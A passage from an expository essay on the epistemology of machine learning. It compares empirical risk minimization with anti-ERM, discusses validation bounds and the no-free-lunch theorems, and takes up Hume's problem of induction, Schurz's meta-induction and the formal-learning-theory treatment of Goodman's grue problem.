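The first section asked why anyone should expect ERM to achieve a lower true risk than anti-ERM, which returns the hypothesis with the most mistakes on the sample. The bound provides an answer, because the same derivation works with the gap turned round, as L_S(h) − L_D(h). Let h° be the worst member of the class. Anti-ERM's choice has at least as high an empirical error as h°, so

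E_S∼Dᵐ [ L_D(anti-ERM(S, H)) ] ≥ L_D(h°) − √( ln|H| / (2m) ).

As the sample grows, ERM's risk approaches that of the best hypothesis in the class, and anti-ERM's approaches that of the worst. Suppose the true risks of the group's 1,000 lines run from 0.25 to 0.75. With 10,000 pictures, ERM's expected risk is at most 0.269 and anti-ERM's is at least 0.731. In general, ERM is sure to have the lower expected risk whenever the true risks of the best and worst hypotheses differ by more than twice the margin. In this example, twice the margin is about 0.037.

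Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an "aberration" to say that these two methods are equally justified. They say nobody has ever stated a condition under which anti-ERM provably does better than ERM with the same class, and they think it very unlikely that anyone could. This asymmetry between ERM and anti-ERM does not depend on any belief about sea bass.

### Validation

Often the group won't know which class to supply. *Validation* uses the data to choose among several candidates. The simplest version, two-fold forward-validation, takes the sample and a list of N learning methods, for example ERM with polynomial curves of degree 1, degree 2, and so on up to degree N. It runs every method on the first half of the sample, which yields N hypotheses, and returns the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the second half. Two-fold cross-validation repeats the procedure with the halves swapped.

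The guarantee follows from the bound for ERM. After the first stage the N hypotheses no longer change, and the second half of the sample is fresh. Picking the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on it is therefore just ERM over a class with N members and m/2 cases. Putting these numbers into the bound gives a margin of √(ln N / m). If we then average over the possible first halves, we get

expected risk of forward-validation ≤ lowest expected risk among the N methods + √( ln N / m ),

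where each method's expected risk is what it achieves with half the sample. With ten degrees to choose from and 10,000 pictures, the margin is 0.015. The group can thus put a class into the list that might overfit badly without losing much if it does. What it gives up is half of the pictures for learning, since each candidate sees only 5,000.

By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation approaches the worst method on the list. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, still ranks the two procedures equally, but he admits that it is difficult to produce a labeling on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He thinks scientists share an undisputed implicit prior that favours cross-validation, though nobody has managed to write it down.

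But someone who prefers cross-validation doesn't need such a prior, because the bound holds for every source separately. Whether the preference matters in practice depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, and this difference is central to the conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems.

### Why the guarantees and the no-free-lunch theorems are compatible

Under the uniform distribution over sources, ERM and anti-ERM with the same class both have an expected risk of exactly 1/2 on unseen cases. This seems to contradict the bounds, which imply that ERM approaches the best hypothesis in the class and anti-ERM the worst. The bounds hold for every source, so they also hold on average under any distribution over sources, including the uniform one.

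The theorem leaves out the cases in the sample and the bounds include them, but this difference can't be the whole explanation, since the two measures of risk are practically equal when there are many possible cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the puzzle by showing that, under the uniform distribution, the best and the worst hypothesis are almost equally bad. Here ε is the margin in the bounds, and δ is the largest difference between the two measures of risk. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that ERM's average true risk is at least 1/2 − δ. The bound implies that the average risk of the best hypothesis in the class is at most ε lower than ERM's, so it is at least 1/2 − ε − δ. The same argument for anti-ERM shows that the worst hypothesis has an average risk of at most 1/2 + ε + δ.

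Suppose each case has 40 yes-or-no features, every combination of features is equally likely, and the learner has 10,000 labelled cases and 1,000 hypotheses. Then ε is 0.019 and δ is about one part in a hundred million. The best hypothesis has an average risk of at least 0.481 and the worst has an average risk of at most 0.519, whichever 1,000 hypotheses the user chose.

The real spread is much smaller still. Under the uniform distribution, each of the 2⁴⁰ possible cases, about a trillion, has its own probability of being labelled 1, independent of all the others. The risk of a hypothesis chosen in advance is an average of about a trillion independent numbers, so its standard deviation is less than one millionth. Someone who adopts the uniform distribution is therefore practically certain that every hypothesis in the class will do about as badly as a coin toss. ERM still finds nearly the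 best hypothesis in the class, but even the best one predicts hardly better than chance.

The contradiction can also be stated without the uniform distribution. Since all methods have the same average, there can be particular sources on which anti-ERM does better than ERM. The bounds allow such sources only if the true risks of the best and worst hypotheses differ by less than 2ε, or about 0.037 in the example, so the choice of hypothesis makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald look at the most striking case, in which anti-ERM does better than a coin flip and ERM does worse. In that case, every hypothesis in the class has a risk within about ε of 1/2.

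The textbook theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also fits this account. It implies that ERM with straight lines fails on some source where another method succeeds. The other method can't be choosing from the same lines, because ERM comes close to the best line on every source. It must use a different class, perhaps one that contains the crooked border that separates the fish. The failure is a reason to doubt the class of lines for that source, and running ERM again with a better class may fix it.

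Wolpert has two objections to using results of this sort against his theorems. Suppose method A has a lower risk than method B on every labeling, where the risk includes cases in the sample. He argues that it doesn't follow that A has a lower risk on unseen cases under every distribution over labelings, however large the set of possible cases is. He is right. If two methods agree on all unseen cases but only one reproduces the labels in a noise-free sample, that one has the lower risk on every labeling, yet it is no better on unseen cases. But the bound for ERM limits ERM's distance from the best hypothesis in the class rather than ranking two methods, and switching to unseen cases increases that limit by at most δ.

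His other objection is that the reasoning behind these results is "backwards". It fixes the labeling, which nobody knows, and averages over samples, although we know which sample the learner has. A Bayesian would do the opposite and calculate the expected risk given the actual sample, which requires a prior over labelings. Sterkenburg wants to close the gap between the average over samples and the actual sample with an argument in the style of Fisher or Neyman. Statisticians have long disputed whether such arguments are acceptable, and the bounds can't settle that dispute.

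### Where the guarantees give out

The guarantee for pragmatic Bayesian learning no longer holds when the model lacks the true rule but contains one that predicts well. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a case in which no amount of data helps. They turn plain hypotheses into probabilistic rules in a standard way, by assuming that the best hypothesis is equally likely to err on every case, which is false in their example.

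One hypothesis in the example is good, with a true risk of 0.2. Infinitely many others are bad, with a true risk of 0.35. All the bad ones are correct on the easy 30 per cent of cases, and on the hard cases each predicts at random, independently of the others. After 10,000 cases, a particular bad hypothesis has a chance of roughly 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ of having been correct on every hard case. But because there are infinitely many bad hypotheses, one of the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ or so will probably have been correct on all 10,000.

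The method goes wrong when it weighs this lucky hypothesis against the good one. A common prior for infinite lists gives the hypothesis in position k a probability not much less than 1/k, so the lucky one starts with about 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰. The good hypothesis starts much higher, but it has made about 2,000 mistakes and gives the observed labels a probability of only about 1 in 2⁷²⁰⁰. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gives the labels leaves the lucky one with a far higher posterior probability. With more data, the exponents grow in proportion and another lucky hypothesis replaces the old one. In the extreme case, the best hypothesis has a risk of 0.20, while the Bayesian method's risk stays near 0.36 however much data it sees.

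The same perfect records would also lead ERM to choose wrongly, but its guarantee doesn't cover a class this rich. Grünwald and Langford show that the prior alone doesn't cause the failure, because a method that uses the same prior but minimizes an upper bound on true risk converges to the best hypothesis.

This example is artificial, but in practice models are usually wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the posterior then typically settles on the rule closest to the true source, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure heavily penalizes a rule for giving a low probability to something that happens, so the closest rule may not be the one that mislabels the fewest cases. More data reduces the influence of the prior but generally not the effect of a wrong model. The remedies Jewson reviews include giving the data less weight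 in the calculation and replacing the probability of the labels with the error the user cares about, such as the number of misclassified cases. The second remedy makes Bayesian learning more like ERM.

ERM has weaknesses even with a manageable class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Marco Loog and colleagues' finding that its risk can temporarily rise as a small sample grows. This is consistent with the bound, which sets only an upper limit. They also point out that ERM often gives better results if it minimizes a smoother quantity than the number of mistakes.

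Validation fails when there are too many candidates. Suppose a learner has 10,000 cases with 5,000 features each and must choose which features to use. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible selections, and treating each as a candidate gives a margin of 0.59. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend methods with a built-in penalty for problems like this. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that the effective amount of selection may easily be of this order for models with billions of parameters, and describes many popular public datasets as heavily overfitted.

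The proof also requires a list of hypotheses that doesn't depend on the held-back cases. If the group looks at the validation results, thinks of a new class and tests it on the same pictures, the formula no longer applies with N equal to the number of classes tried. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) addresses an extreme form of this problem, in which an automated search writes new prediction programs without any fixed limit. The search has its own data, and only a few finished programs go on to validation with fresh data, so the bound depends on the number of finished programs. If the final selection reused the search data, the bound would have to cover every program that the search could have written.

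Even a valid bound applies only to predictive error. Validation is a poor way to identify which features are really connected with the label, because an unnecessary feature may do little harm to the predictions. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) cautions that cross-validation may fail to identify the smallest correct model, particularly when there are many candidates.

Some methods have no obvious place for a model. The k-nearest-neighbour method gives a new picture the majority label among the k labelled pictures closest to it in the square. With k = 1 it makes no mistakes on the sample, provided that identical points never carry different labels, and it typically overfits. Validation can choose k. With 10,000 pictures, half of them used for learning, there are at most 5,000 values to try, and the margin is 0.029. This guarantee is relative to the list of values, so it doesn't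 show that any of them works well. Sterkenburg notes that nearest-neighbour learning eventually reaches the lowest possible risk on every source, though it can take arbitrarily long.

Other methods have a model that is easy to miss. Mathematicians can rewrite a support vector machine, which appears to need only data, as a penalized form of ERM over a class that one of the machine's settings determines. Neural networks are harder to divide into a method and a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore claim only that many standard methods are model-dependent.

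A reviewer of their paper objected more generally that ERM is biased whatever the class, because it relies on the assumption that the evidence so far is not misleading. They agree, and reply that this assumption is already part of the formal problem, in which all cases come independently from one fixed source. For that problem, the bias towards trusting the sample is provably good, and the opposite bias of anti-ERM is provably bad. They think the independence condition can be relaxed somewhat, as long as the source stays stable over time, but not much further.

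Outside these limits, ERM could do worse than anti-ERM. In the river example, suppose the large fish in June are sea bass and the small ones are mullet, but by November large mullet have arrived and most of the bass are young and small. The line that did best on the June pictures could then be among the worst in November, and anti-ERM might have picked a better one from the same pictures.

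## Whether a relative justification answers the problem of induction

With the guarantee for empirical risk minimization (ERM), the conservation group must still defend its hypothesis class and its belief that new pictures will come from the same source as the sample. If Hume was right, no defence of either can succeed.

### Hume's argument

Suppose the group's line has labelled pictures well all summer, and the group expects it to do so next week. Hume asked what supports such an inference. He held that it relies on the principle that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He considered the two ways someone might support this principle and rejected both.

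The first way is to deduce it without relying on experience. This fails because we can suppose without contradiction that next week's fish will look quite different. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of this half of the argument. The theorems rule out a proof, from logic and mathematics alone, that a data-only method will do well.

The second way is to appeal to experience. Nature has been uniform so far, so it will presumably remain uniform. But this argument infers the future from the past, so it relies on the principle it is meant to support. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, illustrates the problem with Wesley Salmon's example of a counter-inductivist, who always expects the opposite of what past experience suggests. Counter-induction has failed in the past, so the counter-inductivist concludes that it will succeed in the future. This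 reasoning exactly parallels the inductivist's but supports the opposite policy.

Some philosophers reply that the circle is harmless. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) distinguishes *premise-circular* arguments, which assume their conclusion, from *rule-circular* ones, which merely use the rule they are meant to support. Rule-circularity may not always be a fault, but it is doubtful that a rule-circular argument could rationally convince an opponent. Salmon's example suggests that it couldn't, since the counter-inductivist has a rule-circular argument for counter-induction too.

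According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a significant number of philosophers accept that the problem is insoluble. Bertrand Russell thought that if it were insoluble, there would be "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

### One assumption or many

Hume's argument starts from the premise that all inductions rely on the same principle. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks this premise comes from a logical slip called a *quantifier shift*. It consists in moving from the first of these statements to the second:

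- Every inductive inference needs some assumption about the world.
- There is some assumption about the world that every inductive inference needs.

The second statement doesn't follow. Every lock can have a key without there being one key that opens every lock. Samir Okasha agrees with Sober and similarly criticizes Hume's view of method, because Hume also took for granted that inductive inference follows universal rules.

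Joining all the local assumptions into one long statement would give a single principle that supports every inference, but no inference would need all of it. A conclusion about sea bass, for example, doesn't depend on how metals behave. A general principle of uniformity is also hard to state. The claim that everything stays as it was is false, because fish migrate and seasons change, and the weaker claim that some things stay as they were, though true, supports no particular prediction.

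Sterkenburg and Grünwald also see Hume's presupposition in the debate over the no-free-lunch theorems. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost, for example, proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning" that the process presenting us with learning problems makes some of them more probable than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it highly implausible that people who use learning methods rely on such a general assumption.

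ERM's guarantee always requires independent draws from one fixed source, but this doesn't make it a counterexample, because what the requirement assumes about the world changes with the application. For the conservation group, it is an assumption about the pictures from one camera during one period. That assumption could be true while the corresponding one about a hospital's X-rays is false. They are separate local assumptions with the same form.

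### The regress

Even if Hume made this slip, a sceptic can still ask what justifies any of the local assumptions. Suppose the group chose straight lines because a survey in a neighbouring river found a nearly straight border. This reason depends on the assumption that the same features separate the fish in both rivers. Biologists might support that assumption with studies of how sea bass grow, but those studies rely on further inductions. The chain of reasons can go on forever, return to an earlier reason or stop at an unsupported assumption. Sober himself stresses that local assumptions need justification too.

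Hume's circle has thus become a regress, and *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* doubts that this defeats the sceptic. Okasha is more hopeful. He finds an endless demand for further reasons "somehow less problematic" than a practice that depends on "an enormous, untestable assumption about the way the world is".

Okasha's point has some merit. The group can check whether the border has moved by labelling 50 pictures in November, although the check assumes that the volunteers still recognize sea bass. Nobody could run a similar check on the uniformity of nature as a whole. But testing each assumption by relying on the others should not persuade a sceptic who doubts them all at once. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think Okasha's point settles the matter either. They value the local view because it is much closer to actual enquiry, where people defend particular assumptions and never a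 general principle of uniformity.

### Norton's material theory

The philosopher of science John Norton draws a more radical conclusion. According to his *material theory of induction*, there are no general rules of induction, and each induction is always justified by some fact about its subject matter. For example, a chemist who has melted a few samples of bismuth can infer that all bismuth melts at the same temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. Someone who has melted a few samples of wax can't draw the same conclusion about wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Both inferences have the form "some A are B, so all A are B", so their form can't be what makes the first one good.

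Norton believes that this blocks Hume's argument, since it leaves no general rule to justify. In 2010, the philosopher Thomas Kelly questioned whether it does. The fact about chemical elements is itself a generalization that chemists reached by induction. If Norton is right, some further fact must have justified that induction, and the regress begins again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Kelly. They also mention Marc Lange, who disagrees with the local view and cites examples from the history of science in which researchers made inductions with very little background theory.

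Norton rejects general rules, including the Bayesian procedure, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep such rules and use the hypothesis class to take local facts into account.

### Starting from beliefs that nobody doubts

Philosophers in the pragmatist tradition reject the sceptic's demand. Charles Sanders Peirce held that inquirers cannot begin by doubting everything and must start with "all the prejudices which we actually have". He thought that merely writing down a question about a belief doesn't create a real doubt about it. Isaac Levi took from Peirce the principle that people need to justify changes in their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already hold. He called the contrary view "pedigree epistemology", and Bas van Fraassen has rejected a similar "defensive epistemology". *Epistemology and theory of machine learning* (Sterkenburg 2023) describes the alternative as "forwards-looking".

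On this view, the regress ends when there is no real doubt left to resolve. The group can rely on the survey of the neighbouring river if it has no reason to question it. But it has a real doubt to resolve about the change of season, because it knows that the mix of species shifts in autumn.

Learning theory fits this project well. Sterkenburg argues that people always come to a learning problem with some prior knowledge, and that they can use model-relative guarantees to decide how to proceed from it. Pedro Domingos, the critic of the second razor, likewise calls induction a "knowledge lever" that turns a little knowledge into a lot.

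Pragmatists must hold that a rule for changing beliefs can be justified even when the initial beliefs are not. De Canson (2025) argues in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* that this is incoherent for the Bayesian rule, which tells people to change their probabilities only as much as new evidence requires. In the earlier example, a group that gave the line a prior probability of 0.98 still preferred it after ten pictures on which the curve had done better. If the 0.98 was only a prejudice, it is hard to see why the group should stay as close to it as the evidence allows. Anyone who recommends the rule therefore endorses the prior as well, so the prior also needs a justification.

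This objection has less force against ERM. The bound implies only that, if the group is going to choose a straight line, the one with the fewest mistakes on the sample will on average be nearly as good as the best. It doesn't require the group to keep using straight lines, and it holds even if the group picked them on a whim. De Canson allows that the Bayesian rule also has a purely conditional version, which popular arguments support, but points out that this version doesn't determine which conclusions people should adopt. The same is true of ERM, because advice to rely on the chosen line requires a reason to think that some line is good.

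Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this limit. An absolute justification of a learning method's conclusions would have to justify the class and the assumptions in the formal problem, such as the fixed source. They expect that tracing back the reasons for these will soon lead to assumptions that nobody reached by machine learning. The sceptical question about learning methods then becomes Hume's original question, and they think the no-free-lunch theorems don't deepen it. They claim only that, given a model, some methods are provably better than others.

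They also concede that the local view doesn't fully explain why induction works as well as it does. Wolpert called this success "a rather profound (if somewhat philosophical) paradox". A model-relative guarantee explains good results only where the model was good, and it doesn't explain how people so often choose good models.

### Meta-induction

Schurz thinks that induction can be justified without any assumption about the data. He starts from Hans Reichenbach's idea that induction may be the best available policy even if nobody can show that it will succeed. Schurz calls this an *optimality* justification. An optimal method can still do badly, provided that every alternative does badly too.

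The possibility of a clairvoyant who predicts better than any inductive method is a problem for Reichenbach's argument. As *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* recounts, Reichenbach saw that an inductivist could notice the clairvoyant's success, but he did not develop the observation. Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, adds that Reichenbach never argued that anyone could carry out a strategy of following the best predictor. Schurz's *meta-induction* is such a strategy, which applies induction to the track records of methods instead of to events.

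The setting is a *prediction game*. Every morning, N predictors each announce a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the oatmeal will be tasty. The meta-inductivist sees these numbers and the predictors' past records, then announces its own number. The outcome is 1 if the oatmeal is tasty and 0 if it is not. Everyone incurs a loss between 0 and 1, for instance the distance between their number and the outcome. The outcomes don't have to come from a fixed source, and some predictors may be trying to mislead the meta-inductivist.

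The obvious strategy of copying whichever predictor has the best record so far can fail completely. Suppose one predictor always announces 1 (tasty), the other always announces 0 (not tasty), and the strategy copies the first when their records are equal. On the first morning the strategy announces 1, and the oatmeal is not tasty. The second predictor now leads, so the next morning the strategy announces 0, and the oatmeal is tasty. The records are equal again, and the cycle can repeat forever. If it does, the strategy is wrong every morning, although each predictor is right every other morning.

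Schurz therefore uses a weighted average of all the predictions. A predictor whose total loss so far is Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ), where η is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights favour good records. The loss must be *convex*, which means that the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses. If the number of rounds n is known in advance, setting η = √(8 ln N / n) guarantees, for every possible sequence of outcomes, that

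average loss of the meta-inductivist ≤ average loss of the best predictor + √( ln N / (2n) ).

The proof follows the total weight W, which is the sum of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all predictors. W starts at N, and it always remains at least as large as the best predictor's own weight, exp(−ηL*). In each round, W is multiplied by a weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's result, which the proof for ERM also used, implies that this factor is at most exp(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the weighted average of the predictors' losses in that round. By convexity, the meta-inductivist loses no more than a. If L is the meta-inductivist's total loss after n rounds, then

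exp(−ηL*) ≤ N exp(−ηL + η²n/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn gives

(L − L*) / n ≤ ln N / (ηn) + η/8.

The right-hand side has the same form as in the proof for ERM, and the chosen η again minimizes it.

With ten predictors and 1,000 mornings, the margin is 0.034. If the best predictor loses 0.20 per morning on average, the meta-inductivist loses at most 0.234. Schurz's own version adjusts η in every round, so it doesn't require knowing the length of the game. Its margin is larger, at 1.77 × √(ln N / n), or 0.085 in this example.

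| | ERM | Meta-induction |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A hypothesis class | A pool of predictors |
| Assumption about the data | Independent draws from one fixed source | None |
| Standard of comparison | The best hypothesis in the class | The predictor with the lowest total loss |
| What the guarantee covers | New cases from the source | The average over the rounds played |

The theorem applies only if the forecaster can announce averages. Someone who has to say either "tasty" or "not tasty" can be wrong every morning, as in Putnam's construction. Choosing at random in proportion to the weights restores the bound, on average over the random choices, but only if the outcomes don't depend on those choices. Schurz considers that assumption unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He instead proposes a group of k meta-inductivists who divide their guesses in proportion to the weights.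 This adds at most 1/(2k) to their average loss, or 0.05 for a group of ten.

### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

The theorem by itself does not favour scientific methods over clairvoyants. Schurz argues for ordinary induction in a second, empirical step. Inductive methods have so far predicted better than the accessible alternatives, so a meta-inductivist should continue to favour them. He argues that this appeal to past success is no longer circular, because meta-induction has an independent mathematical justification.

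This step is less secure than the theorem, because the theorem guarantees nothing about the next stretch of the game. Suppose a scientific predictor loses 0.1 per morning for 1,000 mornings while a rival loses 0.5. Then, for 100 mornings, the scientific predictor is completely wrong and the rival is completely right. Their total losses are now 200 and 500, so the scientific predictor is still the best overall. The meta-inductivist, who followed it throughout, has kept within the bound, so the policy of favouring science was optimal in Schurz's sense, but the meta-inductivist was still wrong on practically all of the last 100 mornings.

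The guarantee is also of little use if every predictor in the pool is poor. Schurz agrees, and recommends applying meta-induction on top of the best methods one can find, while always looking for better ones. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that the proposal therefore needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. Schurz has a theorem for growing pools, which requires the number of methods, N, to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, n. This is probably because the bound depends on ln N divided by n, which would not shrink if N grew exponentially.

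Another option is to include every method from the start. In the 2026 chapter on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg examines a pool of all the predictors that a computer could run. There are infinitely many, but their initial weights can still sum to 1. The loss is *logarithmic*, which means that a predictor that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of −log p. On every sequence, the total loss of the weighted average of their predictions exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's initial weight. If w is 1/1,024 and the logarithm has base 2, the excess is never more than 10, however long the sequence is.

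This would be close to a universal guarantee if a computer could calculate the average, but no computer can. A guarantee for a usable method requires choosing a smaller pool, much as ERM requires choosing a hypothesis class.

### Wolpert's criticism

Wolpert wrote his 2021 paper in response to Schurz's book on meta-induction. He accepts the theorem but denies that it solves Hume's problem. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to meta-induction too, so it does no better than any other strategy when performance is averaged over all sequences with equal weight.

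Schurz's theorem is compatible with this because it compares methods on one sequence at a time. Suppose one predictor always announces 1 and another always announces 0. If the oatmeal is tasty every morning, the meta-inductivist does better than the always-0 predictor by nearly 1 per round. The meta-inductivist does not do worse than the always-0 predictor by more than the small margin on any sequence. Since their averages over all sequences are equal, the meta-inductivist must fall slightly behind on many sequences to offset large gains on a few. Wolpert argues that under the usual versions of Bayesian decision theory, this pattern gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

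He also questions how much the theorem has to do with science. Scientists consider only a few theories at a time, and they don't revise their choice after every new observation. Predicting the next item in a sequence is only one kind of induction.

Schurz replied in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that Wolpert's average gives probability zero to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates. He sees no reason to exclude these sequences in advance, since there are uncountably many of them and they are the only ones on which intelligent prediction can succeed.

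Schurz concedes that, for a limited number of rounds and with a linear loss, the equal-weight average is the same for every method. He defends meta-induction on the ground that it does very well on regular sequences and avoids large losses on irregular ones, in exchange for a small regret. He cites computer simulations he published with Paul Thorn in 2022.

The value of this defence depends on how one ranks methods under complete uncertainty. If one weights all sequences equally, the gains and losses cancel, but the earlier objections to that weighting apply here too. Someone who assigns no probabilities to sequences can't calculate an expected loss, and it is sensible for them to want a limit on how far they can fall behind. Wolpert's criticism doesn't undermine this reason, but it does show that ranking methods by their worst-case regret is a further commitment, which a sceptic could decline.

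Part of the exchange rests on a misunderstanding. Wolpert takes Schurz to recommend a prior that makes all frequencies of 1s equally probable, and objects that statistical physics gives equal probability to patterns instead. Schurz answers that he never recommended such a prior and that meta-induction doesn't need one.

Wolpert's remaining objection extends his example of cross-validation and anti-cross-validation to every method and its opposite. He concludes that no method is sure to succeed in every case where some method does. Schurz replies that his theorem covers only *accessible* methods, whose predictions and records the meta-inductivist can see. Once the opposite method joins the pool of accessible methods, the meta-inductivist's success approaches that method's success wherever it is best. This reply works for methods in the pool, but the theorem does not limit how far the meta-inductivist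 can fall behind a better predictor outside it.

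## Means-ends analysis and the argument that simplicity shortens inquiry

Schurz's meta-induction is one descendant of Reichenbach's defence of induction as the best available policy. Reichenbach defended only one rule, which estimates an event's long-run frequency by its frequency so far. If the frequency settles on a value, the rule's estimates converge to it. His student Hilary Putnam extended the reasoning to questions of every kind, and the work of Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s led to a field called formal learning theory. The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and Konstantin Genin have used it to argue that preferring simple theories shortens the route to the truth, even when the truth is complex.

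### Questions, assumptions and standards of success

The field uses *means-ends analysis* to work out which kinds of success are attainable with which assumptions and methods. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, starts from a question with several mutually exclusive answers. Background assumptions specify which endless sequences of observations are possible. The analyst then chooses a standard of success and asks whether any method can meet it. The literature calls the answers "hypotheses". They are claims about the world, unlike the hypotheses in the fish example, which are rules for labelling pictures.

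The basic standard for a method is *reliability*, which means that on every possible sequence of observations, it eventually gives the right answer and never gives it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold method answers "yes" until a raven of another colour appears, then "no". It is reliable because it is right from the start if all ravens are black, and right from the first exception if they are not. A sceptical method that never goes beyond the evidence makes no mistakes, but if all ravens are black it never answers the question. This argument against the sceptic holds even though the next raven could always be white.

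Reliability does not require probabilities or independent draws from a fixed source, but it guarantees much less than the bound for empirical risk minimization (ERM). It sets no limit on how many observations a method will need, and the ornithologist never learns that the method has reached its final answer.

### Characterization theorems

Some questions have no reliable method. A *characterization theorem* states exactly which questions, under which assumptions, allow a given standard of success. Call a claim *refutable* if some finite run of observations will contradict it when it is false. The theorem for reliability is that a reliable method exists if and only if each answer is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable claims joined by "or".

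Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations can contradict either answer, because any swans of the wrong colour could be exceptions. But the first answer amounts to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are", and so on. Each of these claims is refutable. The second answer has the same form, so a reliable method must exist. One such method keeps its current answer until more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

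The assumption that one colour eventually takes over is essential, because without it no method can reliably determine whether the number of black swans is finite. An opponent who controls the swans can show white ones until the method answers "finite", then show a black one, and repeat. If this goes on forever, there are infinitely many black swans, but the method keeps returning to "finite". If the method at some point never again answers "finite", the opponent shows only white swans from then on, so the number of black swans is finite and the method fails to settle on the right answer.

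Kelly, quoted by Sterkenburg, calls such results "transcendental deductions", a term from Immanuel Kant, because they show "what sort of knowledge is necessary" for reliable inference. They don't show that anyone has this knowledge. Sterkenburg gives the same role in statistical learning theory to the theorem that characterizes learnability, which the next section covers.

### Green emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain time t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Before t, all the emeralds anyone has examined are both green and grue. Goodman asked why we should then expect emeralds examined later to be green rather than blue.

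In Schulte's version, someone examines emeralds one at a time. The background assumptions allow only that the emeralds are all green, or that they are green up to some point and blue from then on. The switch can come at any emerald.

A method that always predicts that the next emerald will be blue is unreliable, because it never answers "all green" even if that is the truth. But a method can start with the answer "a switch at the third emerald", move to "all green" if the third one is green, and still be reliable. It could even start with a switch at the millionth. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had objected that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run.

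In response, Schulte adds the aim of reaching the truth with as few reversals as possible. A *reversal* happens when a method gives up an answer, either for another one or for none. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave one reason to avoid reversals, which is the burden of retraining a scientific community. The table shows how many reversals two reliable methods make.

| What is true | Method that starts with "all green" | Method that starts with "switch at the third" |
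|---|---|---|
| All green | 0 | 1 |
| Switch at the first or second emerald | 1 | 1 |
| Switch at the third | 1 | 0 |
| Switch at the fourth or later | 1 | 2 |

Each method does better than the other in some world, but in the worst case the first method reverses itself once and the second reverses itself twice.

The same is true of any reliable method that predicts a particular switch after seeing only green emeralds. If green emeralds keep coming, it must eventually change to "all green", since that might be the truth. A blue emerald can then appear and force a second reversal. Every reliable method risks at least one reversal, because it must eventually answer "all green" if only green emeralds appear, and the next one can then be blue.

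A method that gives no answer for the first thousand emeralds can also make at most one reversal. To exclude such delays, Schulte adds speed as an aim. A method meets this standard if no other reliable method reaches the truth at least as soon in every world and sooner in some. He and Kelly proved that the only reliable method that meets this standard and has the smallest worst-case number of reversals is the one that answers "all green" until a blue emerald appears.

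### Why the vocabulary makes no difference

"All green" would still win if English had no short word for green, because the worst-case count depends only on which observations contradict which answers, and translation doesn't change that. Let "bleen" mean blue before time t and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would describe a world of green emeralds as "grue until t, then bleen". This sounds like a switch, but it describes the same emeralds as "all green", so the same observations contradict it.

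The argument depends on an asymmetry between the answers. If there is a switch, a finite run of green emeralds followed by a blue one establishes when it happened, but no finite run establishes that all emeralds are green.

A different set of possible worlds can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the basic pattern is green for nine emeralds and blue from the tenth, and the only alternatives are worlds that follow this pattern up to some point and show the opposite colour at every point after that. A world where all emeralds are green is now one of the alternatives, because it departs from the pattern at the tenth emerald. By the same reasoning as before, the best method predicts blue from the tenth emerald on, even though the first nine were all green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schulte and David Chart have discussed versions in which the analysis favours "grue".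 So the analysis solves Goodman's riddle only if we have already settled which worlds are serious possibilities.

### The efficiency theorem

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, asks how a fixed preference for simplicity could help anyone find a truth that may be complex. The preference can't work as an indicator of the truth, because an indicator has to respond to what it indicates, and Occam's razor favours simplicity whatever the truth is. Kelly compares the razor to a thermometer with no mercury. The razor's eventual convergence on the truth doesn't justify it either, since more data would also correct almost any other initial preference. Kelly therefore looks for an advantage that the razor gives before inquiry reaches the truth.

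This requires a definition of simplicity that doesn't depend on wording. One definition ranks the answers to a question in stages. An answer has rank 0 if some finite run of observations could leave it as the only possible answer. We then set the rank 0 answers aside and give rank 1 to those that observations could single out among the rest, and so on. Answers with higher ranks are simpler. In the emerald problem, every answer that includes a switch has rank 0, and "all green" has rank 1.

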